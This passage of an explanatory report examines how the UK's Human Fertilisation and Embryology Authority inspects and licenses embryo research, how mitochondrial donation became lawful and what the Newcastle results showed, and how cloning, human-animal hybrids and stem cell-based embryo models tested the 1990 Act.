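Inspectors must visit each clinic and research centre at least once every two years. According to the HFEA's *How we regulate*, they come more often after an incident or complaint, and sometimes without warning. With 136 active establishments, the two-year rule requires about 68 inspections a year, and the Authority carried out 92 in 2025–26.

Inspectors grade failings as critical, major or other. A critical failing poses a significant direct risk of harm to a patient, donor or embryo, and the person responsible must act on it immediately. A major failing poses an indirect risk or falls well short of a legal duty. Other failings are lesser departures from good practice. Inspectors mostly compare a laboratory's procedures and records with what they see on the day. This works well against carelessness, but a team that wanted to keep an embryo past 14 days could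 falsify its records. A colleague would then be more likely to expose the team than an inspection every two years.

If an inspection goes badly, the Licence Committee can add conditions to the licence, suspend it, revoke it or refuse to renew it. The Authority has no other sanctions and cannot impose a fine. In practice it also inspects a weak centre more often, or postpones a renewal until the centre has corrected its faults. The committee postponed renewals three times in 2025.

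The recent serious cases have come from treatment rather than research. In 2024 the Authority suspended the licence of Homerton Fertility Centre, a London clinic, after freezing errors that may have led to the loss of patients' embryos. The suspension lasted five months. In January 2026 the committee renewed the clinic's licence for three years, one year less than the maximum. At the end of 2025, ten treatment and storage centres had shorter licences because of compliance concerns, while every research licence ran for its full term. The Authority did not suspend or revoke any licence in 2025.

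The Authority can also search premises under a magistrate's warrant. It searched a London fertility clinic this way in January 2007, but the High Court later ruled that the warrant was unlawful. The case, which also concerned treatment, shows that the courts will check how the Authority uses its strongest investigative power. A regulator with fewer than a hundred staff has reason to be careful after losing such a case.

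Under section 42 of the Act, nobody, including the Authority, can start a prosecution in England and Wales without the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, the head of the public prosecution service. In the best-known criminal case in the field, a court jailed an embryologist in 2003 after he had pretended to transfer embryos to patients, but his convictions were for false accounting and assault rather than for embryo offences under the Act. The threat of ten years in prison may well deter scientists from breaking the 14-day limit, but the lack of well-known prosecutions could mean either that they obey the law or that breaches go unnoticed.

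There is therefore a wide gap between asking a centre to improve and closing it. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026 (Hansard, 2026), several peers asked for a power to fine. Baroness Deech, a former chair of the Authority, wanted regulators to be able to fine clinics "rather than closing" them. Baroness Nargund, a fertility doctor who sits on the Authority's board, argued that suspending a clinic harms patients who are in the middle of treatment.

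This argument is weaker for research. Suspending a laboratory's licence interrupts experiments, but no patient loses a treatment cycle, so the Authority can threaten suspension more credibly. Fines would still help with breaches too serious for a warning but too small to justify stopping a project. They might be less of a burden for a large university than for a clinic, depending on how Parliament set them.

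### The burden on researchers

Lord Winston made the sharpest attack in that debate. Just before the 1990 vote, his team had announced the first pregnancies after embryo testing. He said that one year inspectors called his research laboratory the best they had ever visited. The next year, he said, a different group gave it a terrible review, although nothing the first group had praised had changed. He blamed inspectors who worked in private practice and "were jealous of what we were doing".

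Winston's closest colleague, Kate Hardy, co-authored with him the first work on testing embryos' genes. He said the review left her in tears and that she never did embryo research again, moving instead to work on the ovary. "We lost one of the best scientists we could have had in that field," he told the House. He concluded that the Authority had been important in its time but was no longer fit for purpose, and that IVF should be regulated like other medicine.

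Nargund, who declared her position on the board, replied that the British system was a gold standard and a success. She credited the Authority with helping to cut multiple births from 30 per cent of IVF births in the 1990s to 3 per cent, and with publishing data that showed unequal results for Black and Asian patients. She agreed that the law needed reform but wanted to give the regulator more power. The Bishop of Chelmsford, a former IVF patient of Winston's, supported firm limits and opposed allowing research beyond 14 days.

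Neither of them answered the complaint about research inspections. Multiple births reflect how clinics treat patients, not whether inspectors judge laboratories fairly. Winston's evidence is also thin, because he did not date the episode, was describing criticism of his own laboratory, and spoke on Hardy's behalf. The full-term licences of 2025 suggest that inspectors now rarely find much wrong with research centres. But licence figures omit the scientists his complaint concerns, who leave the field or decide never to apply.

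The danger he described is also hard to remove altogether, because only people who know embryology can judge whether a project needs embryos, and in a country with 23 research centres, many of them will be the applicant's colleagues or rivals. The Crick case suggests a partial remedy. Niakan saw the reviewers' objections and answered them in writing, and a committee with lay members then weighed both sides and published its reasons.

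The Authority also pays little attention to research when it plans reform. PET (2023), a charity that grew out of the Progress campaign of the 1980s, criticised the Authority's consultation on modernising the law for discussing inspection and licensing only in relation to treatment centres. PET wrote that this gave the impression that research was "an afterthought", and asked for more flexibility in how often and in what form inspectors visit researchers. With so few research licences, and none cut short over compliance at the end of 2025, the Authority could probably grant this at little risk, although the Act would still require an inspection every two years.

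## How did mitochondrial donation go from forbidden to licensed?

Ministers have used their power to widen the definition of a permitted embryo only once, for mitochondrial donation. The 2015 regulations allow a licensed clinic to place in a woman an embryo with DNA from three people. They came ten years after the first research licence, and it took two more years to license a clinic.

### A disease that mothers pass on

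Mitochondria are the small structures that supply most of a cell's energy. They have their own DNA, with 37 genes, compared with about 20,000 in the nucleus. Faults in the mitochondrial genes can damage organs that need a lot of energy, such as the brain, heart, muscles and eyes. Some of these diseases kill young children, and others cause blindness in adults. Hyslop, Blakely and colleagues (2025), in *Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease*, estimate that these diseases affect about one birth in 5,000.

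Children inherit their mitochondria only from their mother. In some women, every copy of the mitochondrial DNA has a harmful mutation, so all their children inherit only mutated copies, though not all fall ill. Other women have a mixture of healthy and mutated copies. The proportions shift at random as eggs form, so the same woman can have one child who is nearly free of the mutation and another who is severely ill.

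Embryo testing can help many women who carry a mixture of healthy and mutated mitochondrial DNA. The clinic takes a single cell from each embryo on the third day and prefers embryos in which fewer than 30 per cent of the copies are mutated. Symptoms become more likely above about 60 per cent. But testing cannot help a woman who has only mutated copies, and it rarely helps one who has very few healthy copies. Without mitochondrial donation, these women can use another woman's egg, adopt, have no children or risk having a child with mitochondrial disease.

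### Moving the parents' DNA into a donor's egg

Pronuclear transfer, the technique that Newcastle uses, lets such a woman have a child who is genetically hers but has another woman's mitochondria. Hyslop and colleagues describe the steps:

1. Doctors collect the patient's eggs and usually freeze them until a donor's fresh eggs are available.
2. On the day the donor gives her eggs, the laboratory thaws the patient's eggs and injects one sperm into each egg from both women. The sperm normally comes from the patient's partner.
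3. Eight to thirteen hours later, each fertilised egg contains two pronuclei. One holds the father's nuclear DNA and the other holds the mother's.
4. An embryologist removes the pronuclei from the donor's fertilised egg.
5. The embryologist then takes both pronuclei out of the patient's fertilised egg, exposes them briefly to a fusion agent made from a virus's outer coat, and places them under the shell of the emptied donor egg, which absorbs them.
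6. The embryo grows for five or six days, after which a doctor can place it in the patient's uterus.

The resulting child has nuclear DNA from both parents and nearly all of its mitochondria from the donor. Girls born this way, but not boys, will pass those mitochondria on to their own children. Mitochondrial donation therefore differs from an ordinary medical treatment, whose effects end with the patient.

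When the pronuclei are transferred, a little of the patient's cytoplasm, the fluid around them, comes too and brings some mutated mitochondria. In about a fifth of the stem cell lines that researchers have grown from embryos after mitochondrial donation, the mother's mitochondrial DNA later completely replaced the donor's, and nobody knows why.

Each attempt also uses two fertilised eggs to make one embryo, which makes the technique harder to accept for anyone who believes an embryo deserves protection from the moment of fertilisation. The regulations allow a second technique, maternal spindle transfer, in which the embryologist moves the mother's chromosomes before fertilisation and so destroys no fertilised egg.

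### From a research licence to a vote in Parliament

In 2005 the Authority licensed the Newcastle team to attempt pronuclear transfer for research, but none of the embryos could be placed in a woman. The 2008 Act made that ban explicit but let ministers make an exception for serious mitochondrial disease. Parliament therefore decided how the treatment could become lawful well before anyone knew whether it was safe enough to try.

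Ministers waited seven years to use the power. In 2011 an independent panel of scientists and clinicians began to assess how safe and effective both techniques were, according to the HFEA's *Minutes of Authority meeting 15 December 2016* (2016). The Nuffield Council on Bioethics reviewed the ethics in 2012 and concluded that any treatment should take place in a research setting, with documented monitoring of the children. When Newcastle got its licence, the Council repeated that advice to the Science Media Centre, which supplies journalists with expert comment. The Authority consulted the public in 2012 and reported broad support, provided the techniques were safe enough and closely regulated. Ministers then published draft regulations for comment in the Department of Health's *Mitochondrial Donation* (2014).

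MPs approved the regulations on 3 February 2015 by 382 votes to 128, a majority of three to one, compared with less than two to one for embryo research in 1990. In the Lords, the former Conservative minister Lord Deben proposed that peers withhold approval until a committee of both Houses had looked into safety and legality. According to Law & Religion UK's *Mitochondrial donation approved in UK law* (2015), peers rejected this "fatal amendment" on 24 February by 280 votes to 48. The regulations came into force on 29 October.

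Neither House could amend the text, so a member who wanted to try the treatment on a few patients first, or to limit it to one technique, could only vote for or against the whole text. Supporters could reply that the Authority would impose that kind of caution itself, and it largely did.

### Approving the technique, the clinic and the patient

The regulations alone did not allow anyone to offer the treatment. On 15 December 2016 the Authority's members met and approved its "cautious clinical use", as quoted by BioNews. The Academy of Medical Sciences' *Mitochondrial donation approved for clinical practice*, which welcomed the decision, noted that the expert panel had already judged the techniques safe enough for use in patients. Newcastle offers pronuclear transfer only to women for whom embryo testing would probably fail.

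In 2017 Newcastle Fertility Centre received the first licence to provide the treatment, and in 2023 it was still the only licensed centre. The licence names the embryologists who may carry out the procedure, and the Licence Committee's agenda for March 2026 included a request to add another embryologist.

Newcastle must then apply for each patient separately to the Statutory Approvals Committee, which also rules on embryo testing. Regulations 5 and 8 of the UK Government's 2015 instrument contain the legal test, and the committee must find two things:

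- There is a particular risk that the woman's eggs, or embryos made from them, will have abnormalities caused by mitochondrial DNA.
- There is a significant risk that a person with those abnormalities will have or develop serious mitochondrial disease.

If the committee finds both, it issues a determination that names the woman, and the clinic may use only her eggs. Under the HFEA's (2025) decision tree for maternal spindle transfer, the committee also checks that the clinic has specified the technique, holds the right licence and has named its embryologists. It can approve the application, refuse it or adjourn for more information.

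The requirement that the woman have no other way to have a healthy child comes from the Authority's cautious approach, not from either finding, so the Authority could relax it without going back to Parliament.

Approving patients one at a time is stricter than the system for embryo testing. Once the committee accepts an inherited condition for testing, clinics licensed to test embryos can normally test for it in any family. The approved list had reached 2,001 conditions by the end of 2025. A mitochondrial approval applies to one woman, so the clinic must apply again to treat her sister, even if she carries the same mutation.

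An HFEA table in Parallel Parliament's *In Vitro Fertilisation* gives two dates for each mitochondrial donation case, apparently those of application and decision. One application from December 2017 took almost nine months. Another from July 2018 took more than thirteen, and the table gives no reason. By the second half of 2019, the committee was deciding cases in ten to twelve weeks.

### What the Newcastle team reported

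The clinic's first full results appeared in July 2025 in two papers in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Hyslop and colleagues covered the laboratory work, and *Mitochondrial Donation within a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* (McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues, 2025) covered the patients and children. When the team made its count, the committee had approved all 32 applications it had decided, and four more were pending.

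Of the 32 women, 25 had eggs collected, and the laboratory had tried to fertilise eggs from 22 of them. Three of the 22 produced no normally fertilised egg, so only 19 had pronuclear transfer. In a statement issued when the papers came out, the HFEA (2025) said that 25 women had undergone the procedure, but 25 is the number who had eggs collected.

The embryologists attempted 160 transfers between pairs of fertilised eggs. They succeeded in 127, and 122 of the resulting embryos were intact the next day. Eight women became pregnant. Seven had given birth by the time of the papers, one of them to identical twins, and the eighth was still pregnant.

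In five of the eight children, a standard blood test at birth found no mutated mitochondrial DNA. That test cannot detect levels below about 3 per cent, but more sensitive sequencing of three of the five found less than 0.2 per cent. The other three children had levels of 5, 12 and 16 per cent in their blood. Levels in their urine were slightly higher, up to 20 per cent. The child with 5 per cent had no detectable mutation in the blood at 18 months.

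Hyslop and colleagues also reported on 39 women who had embryo testing to avoid the same group of diseases.

| | Pronuclear transfer | Embryo testing |
|---|---|---|
| Women whose eggs the laboratory tried to fertilise | 22 | 39 |
| Women with a pregnancy confirmed by scan | 8 (36%) | 16 (41%) |
| Embryo transfers to the uterus | 40 | 51 |
| Confirmed pregnancies per embryo transfer | 20% | 39% |
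| Children born | 8 | 18 |
| Mutated share in blood at birth | Undetectable to 16% (8 children) | Undetectable to 7% (10 children tested) |

McFarland and colleagues count only 13 births after embryo testing, because they start from the opening of the NHS service in 2017.

All eight children born after pronuclear transfer were healthy at birth and developing normally, and the oldest was five. One child later had high blood fats, which a change of diet corrected, and an abnormal heart rhythm, which responded to drugs. That child's mother had developed extremely high blood fats during the pregnancy, and the rhythm problem is not a known effect of her mutation. Another child had a form of infant epilepsy that went away without treatment. The team now sends every child born this way for a heart examination at three to six months.

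Comparing the two groups cannot establish which treatment works better, because the clinic chose each woman's treatment according to her genetics. Women with a mixture of healthy and mutated copies generally had embryo testing, and those with very few or no healthy copies had pronuclear transfer. The pronuclear transfer group's lower pregnancy rate per embryo transfer might come from the procedure or from the women's embryos. Their eggs also fertilised normally less often, perhaps because most had been frozen or because the mutation had weakened them.

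The clinic seems to have sorted the patients correctly. The team examined 67 of the fertilised eggs from which it had removed the pronuclei. The eggs came from ten women who had a mixture of copies but chose pronuclear transfer. Seven of the ten had no egg below the 30 per cent threshold, and the other three had one each.

The fall in the mutated share is convincing even without randomisation. Three of the seven mothers had only mutated copies and would have passed on only those, but their four children had 5 per cent or less in their blood at birth. It is less clear that the treatment prevented illness. Five of the eight pregnancies were in women with mutations for Leber hereditary optic neuropathy, which causes sudden loss of sight, usually in young adults. Many carriers never develop it, so some of these children might have kept their sight without treatment. All of them are still too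 young to show whether the treatment prevented the disease.

Eight children are also too few to show much about rare harms. If a complication affected one child in ten, a group of eight would include no case of it about 43 per cent of the time. The doctors could sample only blood, urine and other accessible tissue, where the mutation level may differ from that in the brain or heart. The Authority's code forbids measuring the mutation in an embryo made by pronuclear transfer, and none of the mothers chose to be tested during pregnancy, so nobody knew a child's level until birth.

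Few newer figures have appeared. The Authority had approved 35 patients by 1 July 2025. Papers for the HFEA's *Authority meeting* (2026) in March show that the committee considered five mitochondrial items in 2025, up from one in 2024, and approved them all. The last, in December, was for a woman whose mutation can cause Leigh syndrome, a severe brain disease that usually begins in infancy. None of the first 32 women had that mutation. The committee's lists for April and May, in papers for the HFEA's *Authority meeting* (2026) in July, contain no mitochondrial cases. After that summer's news about clinics abroad, BioNews still gave the number of British children as "at least eight".

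### Thirty-two out of thirty-two

A committee that approves every application may be seeing only strong cases, or it may be unwilling to refuse. Figures from McFarland and colleagues give some support to the first explanation. Doctors referred 196 women to the service. Its advice clinic saw 163, and 133 of them went on to the clinic that assesses women for treatment. By the time of the paper, 70 were going ahead with some form of treatment.

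Most of the women who dropped out did so for reasons other than the legal test. Some became pregnant naturally, and others had come only for information. Of the 51 who stopped after the second clinic, 14 did so because of a low egg supply, poor health or age, and many others because the time was not right. How the clinic divided the women who went ahead is better evidence of selection. It offered embryo testing to 36 women and applied to the committee for about as many, including three for whom testing had already failed. The Newcastle team sent about half its patients to embryo testing, the older method, even though it had developed pronuclear transfer and might have been expected to favour it.

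As for the second explanation, the committee does sometimes refuse. In December 2025 it turned down a request to test embryos for an inherited anaemia, and it approved 96 per cent of the embryo-testing items it considered that year. If it refused 4 per cent of mitochondrial cases too, it would still approve 32 in a row about 27 per cent of the time. The record is therefore consistent both with a committee that never refuses mitochondrial cases and with one that occasionally does. Frequent refusal is unlikely, since a committee that turned down one case in ten would approve 32 in a row only about 3 per cent of the time.

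Refusals have also been rare elsewhere in the Authority. In an older answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care*, a minister said that the Authority's Licence Committee had rejected no research application since March 2011.

The Leber cases come closest to showing how the committee interprets the law. At least 14 of the 32 approved women had one of the three common Leber mutations. The disease causes blindness but seldom kills, and a carrier may well never develop it. The committee must therefore be treating blindness as serious and a risk well short of certainty as significant. Both interpretations are reasonable, and most people would probably share them, but they show that the legal test is less demanding than the phrase "serious mitochondrial disease" might suggest.

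The committee's record of approvals is probably due mostly to the clinic selecting patients before it applies. The clinic must justify every patient in writing and holds the only licence, which it could lose, so it has little reason to submit a weak case. If so, the committee affects which patients are put forward even though it never refuses one, but outsiders can see this only if the clinic reports whom it turned away and why. McFarland and colleagues have now done this, eight years after the service opened.

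The field is also small. Frances Flinter, the geneticist who chairs the committee, co-wrote the 2017 paper that the Newcastle team cites for the principle of cautious use. Its first author is Andy Greenfield, who had chaired the committee that approved the Crick's gene editing. Another author is Peter Braude, one of the scientists who began the campaign for embryo research in 1984. Some of the people who worked out how to introduce the treatment have therefore also been responsible for overseeing it, though this does not make the approvals wrong.

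### Slowness, secrecy and safety

The clinic got its licence twelve years after the research licence, and in the meantime women who might have had healthy children grew too old. Most of that time went on changing the law, and little on processing applications. Researchers were also still improving the method, and Newcastle did not publish the refined version of pronuclear transfer that it now uses until 2016. An earlier start would have exposed the first children to a cruder procedure.

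Treatment remained slow after 2017. The Catholic News Agency reported that the committee had approved 32 patients by 10 May 2023, but the Newcastle papers, published two years later, record only 22 women whose eggs the laboratory had tried to fertilise. A commentator in The Week's *Babies born with DNA from three people hailed as breakthrough* (2025) asked why the other ten had not gone ahead. Three had eggs in storage, and the papers do not explain the remaining seven. Each treatment also needs a donor, and only 25 women had given eggs.

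The complaint about secrecy is stronger. The public learned of the first births in May 2023, through a freedom of information request by The Guardian. The Authority confirmed only that there had been "less than five" by that April. According to Science Chronicle's *U.K. sees success in mitochondrial replacement therapy*, it refused to say more because the details could identify the children. The public waited two more years for any results.

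With so few families, the Authority was right to worry about privacy. But the Newcastle papers later gave each child's sex, birth weight, mutation and proportion of mutated mitochondrial DNA, presumably with the parents' agreement. The Authority could have asked for their agreement sooner, or simply published whether any mutated DNA had carried over. That information would have mattered to women deciding whether to have the treatment, and to doctors in other countries.

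The most serious doubt about safety is that mutated mitochondria may multiply as a child grows. Costa-Borges and Wells (2026), in *Revisiting the promise and pitfalls of mitochondrial replacement therapies*, write that recent data still raise questions about how reliably the techniques prevent disease. Callaway (2025) reported that two of the three Newcastle children with detectable mutations are girls, who could pass them on. Scientists he spoke to said genetic testing in pregnancy could prevent this. The Newcastle team calls the treatment a way to reduce risk and says only more data will establish its place.

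According to The Week, some experts would first test the technique on infertile women who carry no mitochondrial disease, to learn how often the mother's mitochondria return in the child. Those mitochondria would not harm the child, but all the children would face the procedure's other risks without the benefit of avoiding a disease. British law does not allow such a trial.

Another concern is that the donor's mitochondria might not work well with the parents' nuclear DNA. Some mice with mismatched mitochondria perform worse on physical or mental tests, while others live longer. Hyslop and colleagues reply that people of different ancestry have always had children together, which creates new combinations of mitochondrial and nuclear DNA in every generation, and that population studies have found no harm. This eases the concern about mismatch, but a naturally conceived child does not normally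 start life with mitochondria from two women.

### Did it open the way to inherited genetic change?

Opponents of the regulations argued that once Parliament allowed one inherited change, it would find it hard to refuse others. The government accepted that daughters would pass on the donor's mitochondria, but denied that this was genetic modification, which it defined as a heritable change to nuclear DNA. This definition was convenient because it excluded any change to the 37 mitochondrial genes.

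Mitochondrial donation replaces a faulty set of genes with a complete, naturally occurring one, without rewriting any gene or choosing traits such as height. The Act itself limits the exception to serious disease, so ministers cannot use regulations to extend it to infertility or enhancement.

The prediction has not so far come true in Britain, where transferring an embryo with edited nuclear DNA is still absolutely prohibited eleven years after the vote. But the opponents were right that the 2015 vote settled a point of principle. Parliament accepted that doctors may deliberately change what a child's descendants inherit if the disease is serious enough, and anyone who proposes correcting a nuclear gene can now cite that decision.

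### Births in Mexico, Ukraine and Greece

The first child conceived by mitochondrial donation to avoid an inherited disease was born in 2016, before Newcastle had a licence. The mother had lost two children to a mitochondrial mutation. John Zhang, a fertility doctor, created the embryos in New York and transferred them at his clinic in Guadalajara, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Three-person IVF as an infertility solution has a long way to go*. The technique was illegal in the United States, but in Mexico, he said, "there are no rules" (quoted in the Center for Genetics and Society's *This Rogue Doctor Wants to Charge Women $100,000*). He later promoted the method to older women who had no mutation, until the US Food and Drug Administration told him to stop in August 2017.

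Valery Zukin used mitochondrial donation to treat infertility in Kyiv. Two of his patients were 20 weeks pregnant before other scientists had reviewed his results, according to BioEdge's *Ethics ignored in ‘3-person embryo’ technique*. Zukin said ethics committees had approved the work.

The Greek births came from a pilot study of maternal spindle transfer for infertility, which enrolled 25 women, had no control group and led to the birth of six children. In one child, 40 to 60 per cent of the mitochondrial DNA was the mother's. Her mitochondria were healthy, so the child was in no danger, but the same result in a Newcastle family could cause disease. The Newcastle team cites this case as a reason for caution, so British patients have benefited from an experiment that British law forbids.

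In July 2026 *Nature* published an investigation of commercial clinics that sell the technique to women with no mitochondrial disease. BioNews' *Concerns raised over fertility clinics advertising mitochondrial donation* lists clinics in the Bahamas, the Philippines, Albania and Ukraine, which charge more than £5,000 per embryo transfer. They usually claim that young mitochondria will rejuvenate an older woman's eggs.

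The evidence for this is poor. *线粒体替代疗法安全性引发争议* (Liu, 2026), a Chinese summary of the investigation, reports that in the Greek study three of the six women under 36 had a baby, but only three of the 19 aged 36 to 39 did. An earlier study of 30 women produced one birth. Mary Herbert, who helped develop the Newcastle treatment and now leads a trial in Australia, called it fundamentally wrong to sell the procedure without supporting data. Doctors also fear that many children have been born this way without any long-term monitoring.

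The Authority has no power over the fertility treatment a British woman receives in Kyiv or Manila. Tracey Sainsbury, a fertility counsellor in Britain, told BioNews that more patients now ask her about mitochondrial donation, assuming it is similar to the routine injection of sperm into an egg.

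## What happened when science produced things the Act had not foreseen?

Parliament anticipated mitochondrial donation and prepared for it in 2008, but it had not prepared for cloning, embryos made with animal eggs, or embryo-like structures grown from stem cells. As each of these arrived, somebody had to decide whether the 1990 Act covered it. Until that was decided, scientists could not be sure whether they needed a licence or whether the Authority could grant one.

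### Cloning and embryonic stem cells

In 1997 the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. The next year American scientists grew stem cells from human embryos for the first time. The two advances suggested a new kind of medicine, in which doctors would clone an embryo from a patient, take stem cells from it and grow tissue to match the patient's own. But producing a cloned baby would also start with cloning an embryo.

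Before the Authority could license such work, ministers had to extend the Act's list of research purposes. The Authority and a government advisory body on genetics consulted the public in 1998. An expert group under the Chief Medical Officer, set up in June 1999, then backed the research. The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Research Purposes) Regulations 2001* added the new purposes from 31 January 2001, nearly four years after Dolly the sheep was announced.

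The regulations did not mention cloning because the government believed, on its barristers' advice in 1997, that the Act already covered cloned embryos. Two passages in the Act made this doubtful. Section 1 then defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete", but cloning involves no fertilisation. Section 3(3)(d) forbade replacing the nucleus of a cell of an embryo. BioNews' *Never mind the law on cloning* explains that the drafters meant this to outlaw cloning, but the method that worked replaced the nucleus of an egg. Read literally, the Act neither regulated cloned embryos nor banned them. Baroness Knight, a Conservative opponent of embryo research, later told the Lords that a former Attorney-General and a former chairman of the Bar had both warned the government about the gap.

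In the summer of 2001 the ProLife Alliance, an anti-abortion party, took the question to the High Court. On 15 November, in *Regina (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health* (2001), Mr Justice Crane ruled that an embryo made without fertilisation was outside the Act. The Alliance had won, but anyone could now clone a human embryo without a licence, either to experiment on it or to try to make a baby. The ban on cloning babies had rested on the Authority's refusal to license it, and according to the notes to the Department of Health's *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* (2001), that refusal no longer had any effect. The Alliance presumably hoped that Parliament would fill the gap with a complete ban.

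Ministers filled only part of the gap. They appealed against the ruling but did not want to wait for the outcome, because an Italian fertility doctor, Severino Antinori, had announced plans to clone a baby. They introduced a bill six days after the ruling. The Lords took it through all its main stages on 26 November, and the Commons did the same on 29 November. It became law on 4 December, 19 days after the ruling. The new law made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman a human embryo created other than by fertilisation.

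Lord Hunt, the health minister who presented the bill, said its drafters had avoided the word "cloning" because people used it to mean different things (Hansard, 2001). Instead they described the embryos that doctors could transfer. The 2008 Act took this approach further, replacing the emergency law with a definition of a permitted embryo.

The speed annoyed people on both sides. Knight told the Lords that "rushed legislation and good law are bad bedfellows". She complained that the bill left scientists free to make cloned embryos and to grow them in animals or artificial wombs. Baroness Walmsley, who supported cloning for research, said that her party had asked for a ban on cloning babies ten months earlier, and that the Lords committee studying the subject had not been consulted. Both had a point, because the government had long promised this ban and could have passed it without an emergency.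 Lord Hunt conceded that the bill was not comprehensive, and promised another if the appeal failed.

The appeal succeeded on 18 January 2002, when the Court of Appeal restored the Authority's control over cloned embryos (*Regina (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health*, 2002). For the nine weeks between the two rulings, cloning human embryos for research had not required a licence. The Alliance appealed to the House of Lords, whose senior judges were then the country's highest court, and lost again on 13 March 2003.

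In *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle* (2003), Lord Bingham argued that courts should read an Act in the light of its purpose. If judges applied only the literal words, he said, drafters would have to provide for every contingency, and courts could frustrate what Parliament had set out to do. Parliament had passed the 1990 Act to protect live human embryos outside the body, however they were made. The words "where fertilisation is complete" specified when protection began and did not limit the kinds of embryo protected. He compared this with a 1970s case in which a judge decided that a tape recording was a "document" because it conveyed information, as documents do.

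Opponents replied that Parliament had intended the reverse. *Shoddy judgement from Law Lords*, published in BioNews, argued that section 3(3)(d) showed a clear intention to ban human cloning. The objection has some force, because the judges looked past the word "fertilisation" to let the Authority license cloned embryos but did not look past the words "a cell of an embryo" to forbid them. It could be answered that judges should hesitate to stretch an absolute prohibition to cover a technique Parliament had never debated. Still, reading an Act by its purpose gives a clear answer only when the purpose is clear, and in 1990 MPs had agreed to regulate embryo research without agreeing on how far it should go.

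The Authority granted its first licence to make stem cells by cloning in August 2004, seven years after Dolly the cloned sheep was announced. The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* then removed fertilisation from the definition of an embryo and repealed section 3(3)(d) of the 1990 Act.

### Embryos made with animal eggs

Cloning needs many more eggs than women donate. In November 2006 two teams, led by Stephen Minger at King's College London and Lyle Armstrong at Newcastle University, asked the Authority for licences to use animal eggs instead. They planned to replace the nucleus of an animal egg with one from a human cell. The DNA of the result, a cytoplasmic hybrid, would be human except for the small amount of animal DNA in the egg's mitochondria. The teams hoped to derive stem cells from these hybrids, including cells that carried the genes of patients with incurable diseases.

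Since the 2003 judgment, the way an embryo was made no longer mattered, but the Act still applied only to human embryos. According to the Select Committee on Science and Technology's *Fifth Report*, the Authority had received a legal opinion on the status of these hybrids in July 2006, four months before the applications. Later in November it asked a panel of outside experts, and those who replied agreed that such an embryo would contain a complete human genome. Even so, in January 2007 the Authority's chair, Shirley Harrison, could tell MPs only that the work "probably falls within our remit" (Select Committee on Science and Technology's *Minutes of Evidence*, 2007).

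The government made the decision harder in December 2006, when Caroline Flint, the public health minister, published plans to ban human-animal embryos as part of updating the Act. The Authority was now being asked to license, under the existing law, work that ministers meant to outlaw within a couple of years. In January it agreed to regulate the work but decided to hold a consultation before considering the two applications, according to The Scientist's *UK approves hybrid embryos* (2007). The proposed ban brought an outcry from scientists and MPs, and the MPs also criticised the Authority for holding up the applications, according to Dyer's *HFEA is to launch public debate on hybrid animal-human embryos* (2007).

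After months of polls, debates and meetings, the Authority decided in September 2007 that it could license such projects case by case. The HFEA called this "not a total green light". It also reported that 61 per cent of the public were "at ease" with the research, which BioEdge's *Thumbs up for human-animal embryos in UK* dismissed as "creative fudging". The 1985 poll had already shown how much a question's wording could change answers about embryo research, so a figure like this is weak evidence on its own.

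Both teams received one-year licences in January 2008, according to BioCentury's *HFEA grants licenses to use hybrid embryos in research* (2008). They had waited 14 months, whereas Newcastle's cloning licence had taken about three. BioNews, which the research charity PET publishes, complained that the uncertainty would discourage British scientists. The criticism is fair as far as the science goes, but the Authority's claim to jurisdiction could be challenged in court, ministers had announced the opposite policy, and a quick approval might well have strengthened the case for the ban.

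The government dropped the ban, and the 2008 Act allowed the Authority to license work with human-animal embryos. Ministers can adjust the Act's definitions of these embryos as science changes, but cannot repeal the definitions. They can also shorten how long researchers may keep the embryos.

Little came of the research itself. In November 2007, while the Authority was considering the two applications, teams in Japan and the United States announced that they had turned human skin cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells. Their method needed no human or animal eggs, which removed much of the reason for making hybrids. The British teams also struggled to find funding, and hybrid embryos never became an established source of stem cells. Parliament had written detailed rules, with prison terms of up to ten years, for a technique that scientists soon had little use for.

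### Embryo models

Under the right conditions, human stem cells will arrange themselves much as an early embryo does. Some of these stem cell-based embryo models imitate a single tissue, while others, called blastoids, imitate the whole blastocyst. The New World's *Critical Mass* reports that mouse models with added placenta-type cells have developed a primitive beating heart and the beginnings of a brain, and that human models comparable to embryos of about 14 days appeared in 2023. Researchers want to use the models to study why pregnancies fail and how drugs and toxins affect the embryo, without using up donated embryos.

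Since the 2008 Act, being made from stem cells does not in itself stop a model from counting as an embryo in law. But the law does not define what makes something an embryo, and on the usual reading no existing model is one. The surest test would be to place a model in a woman's uterus and see whether it grew into a baby, but almost nobody thinks that would be ethical.

Other British laws do not fill the gap. The rules on human tissue cover donated skin or blood, but stop applying once a laboratory has established a stem cell line from it. A committee of the UK Stem Cell Bank oversees research on cells derived from embryos, but not on reprogrammed skin cells. The gap also affects fertility treatment, because if a model is not an embryo, the ban on transferring any embryo other than a permitted one does not apply to it. In November 2001 the High Court created the same gap for cloned embryos,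 and Parliament had to pass an emergency law to close it.

For now, scientists are regulating themselves. In July 2024 PET and Cambridge Reproduction, a network of researchers at Cambridge University, published a code of practice. It recommends a register of projects and an oversight committee that would review each one and decide how far a particular model may develop. The New World describes the code as the first of its kind. It is voluntary, as was the licensing body that scientists set up in 1985, which worked partly because everyone expected a law to replace it.

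In the same year, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body that examines ethical questions in medicine, published its own review. *Human stem cell-based embryo models* (2024) backed the code and proposed interim limits. Under them, scientists should never develop a model that could feel pain or have awareness, grow one to explore gestation outside the body, or alter the genes of a late-stage model to remove its capacity for pain. The Council also asked Parliament for two changes to the Act. One would ban using models to produce a pregnancy. The other would let ministers set up a regulatory sandbox, a trial period in which researchers work under a regulator's supervision but without the full rules, so that officials could learn which models need strict control.

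The Council opposed treating models as embryos. It feared that an alarming development would push Parliament or ministers into hastily applying the full embryo rules to a wide range of models. Experts told it that this would burden harmless research while missing some models that ought to cause concern. These worries are reasonable, but the group was hardly detached. According to the Council's full report, its members included Kathy Niakan, who by then chaired Cambridge Reproduction, a co-publisher of the code the group was assessing, and Andy Greenfield and Frances Flinter, who had both worked on mitochondrial donation.

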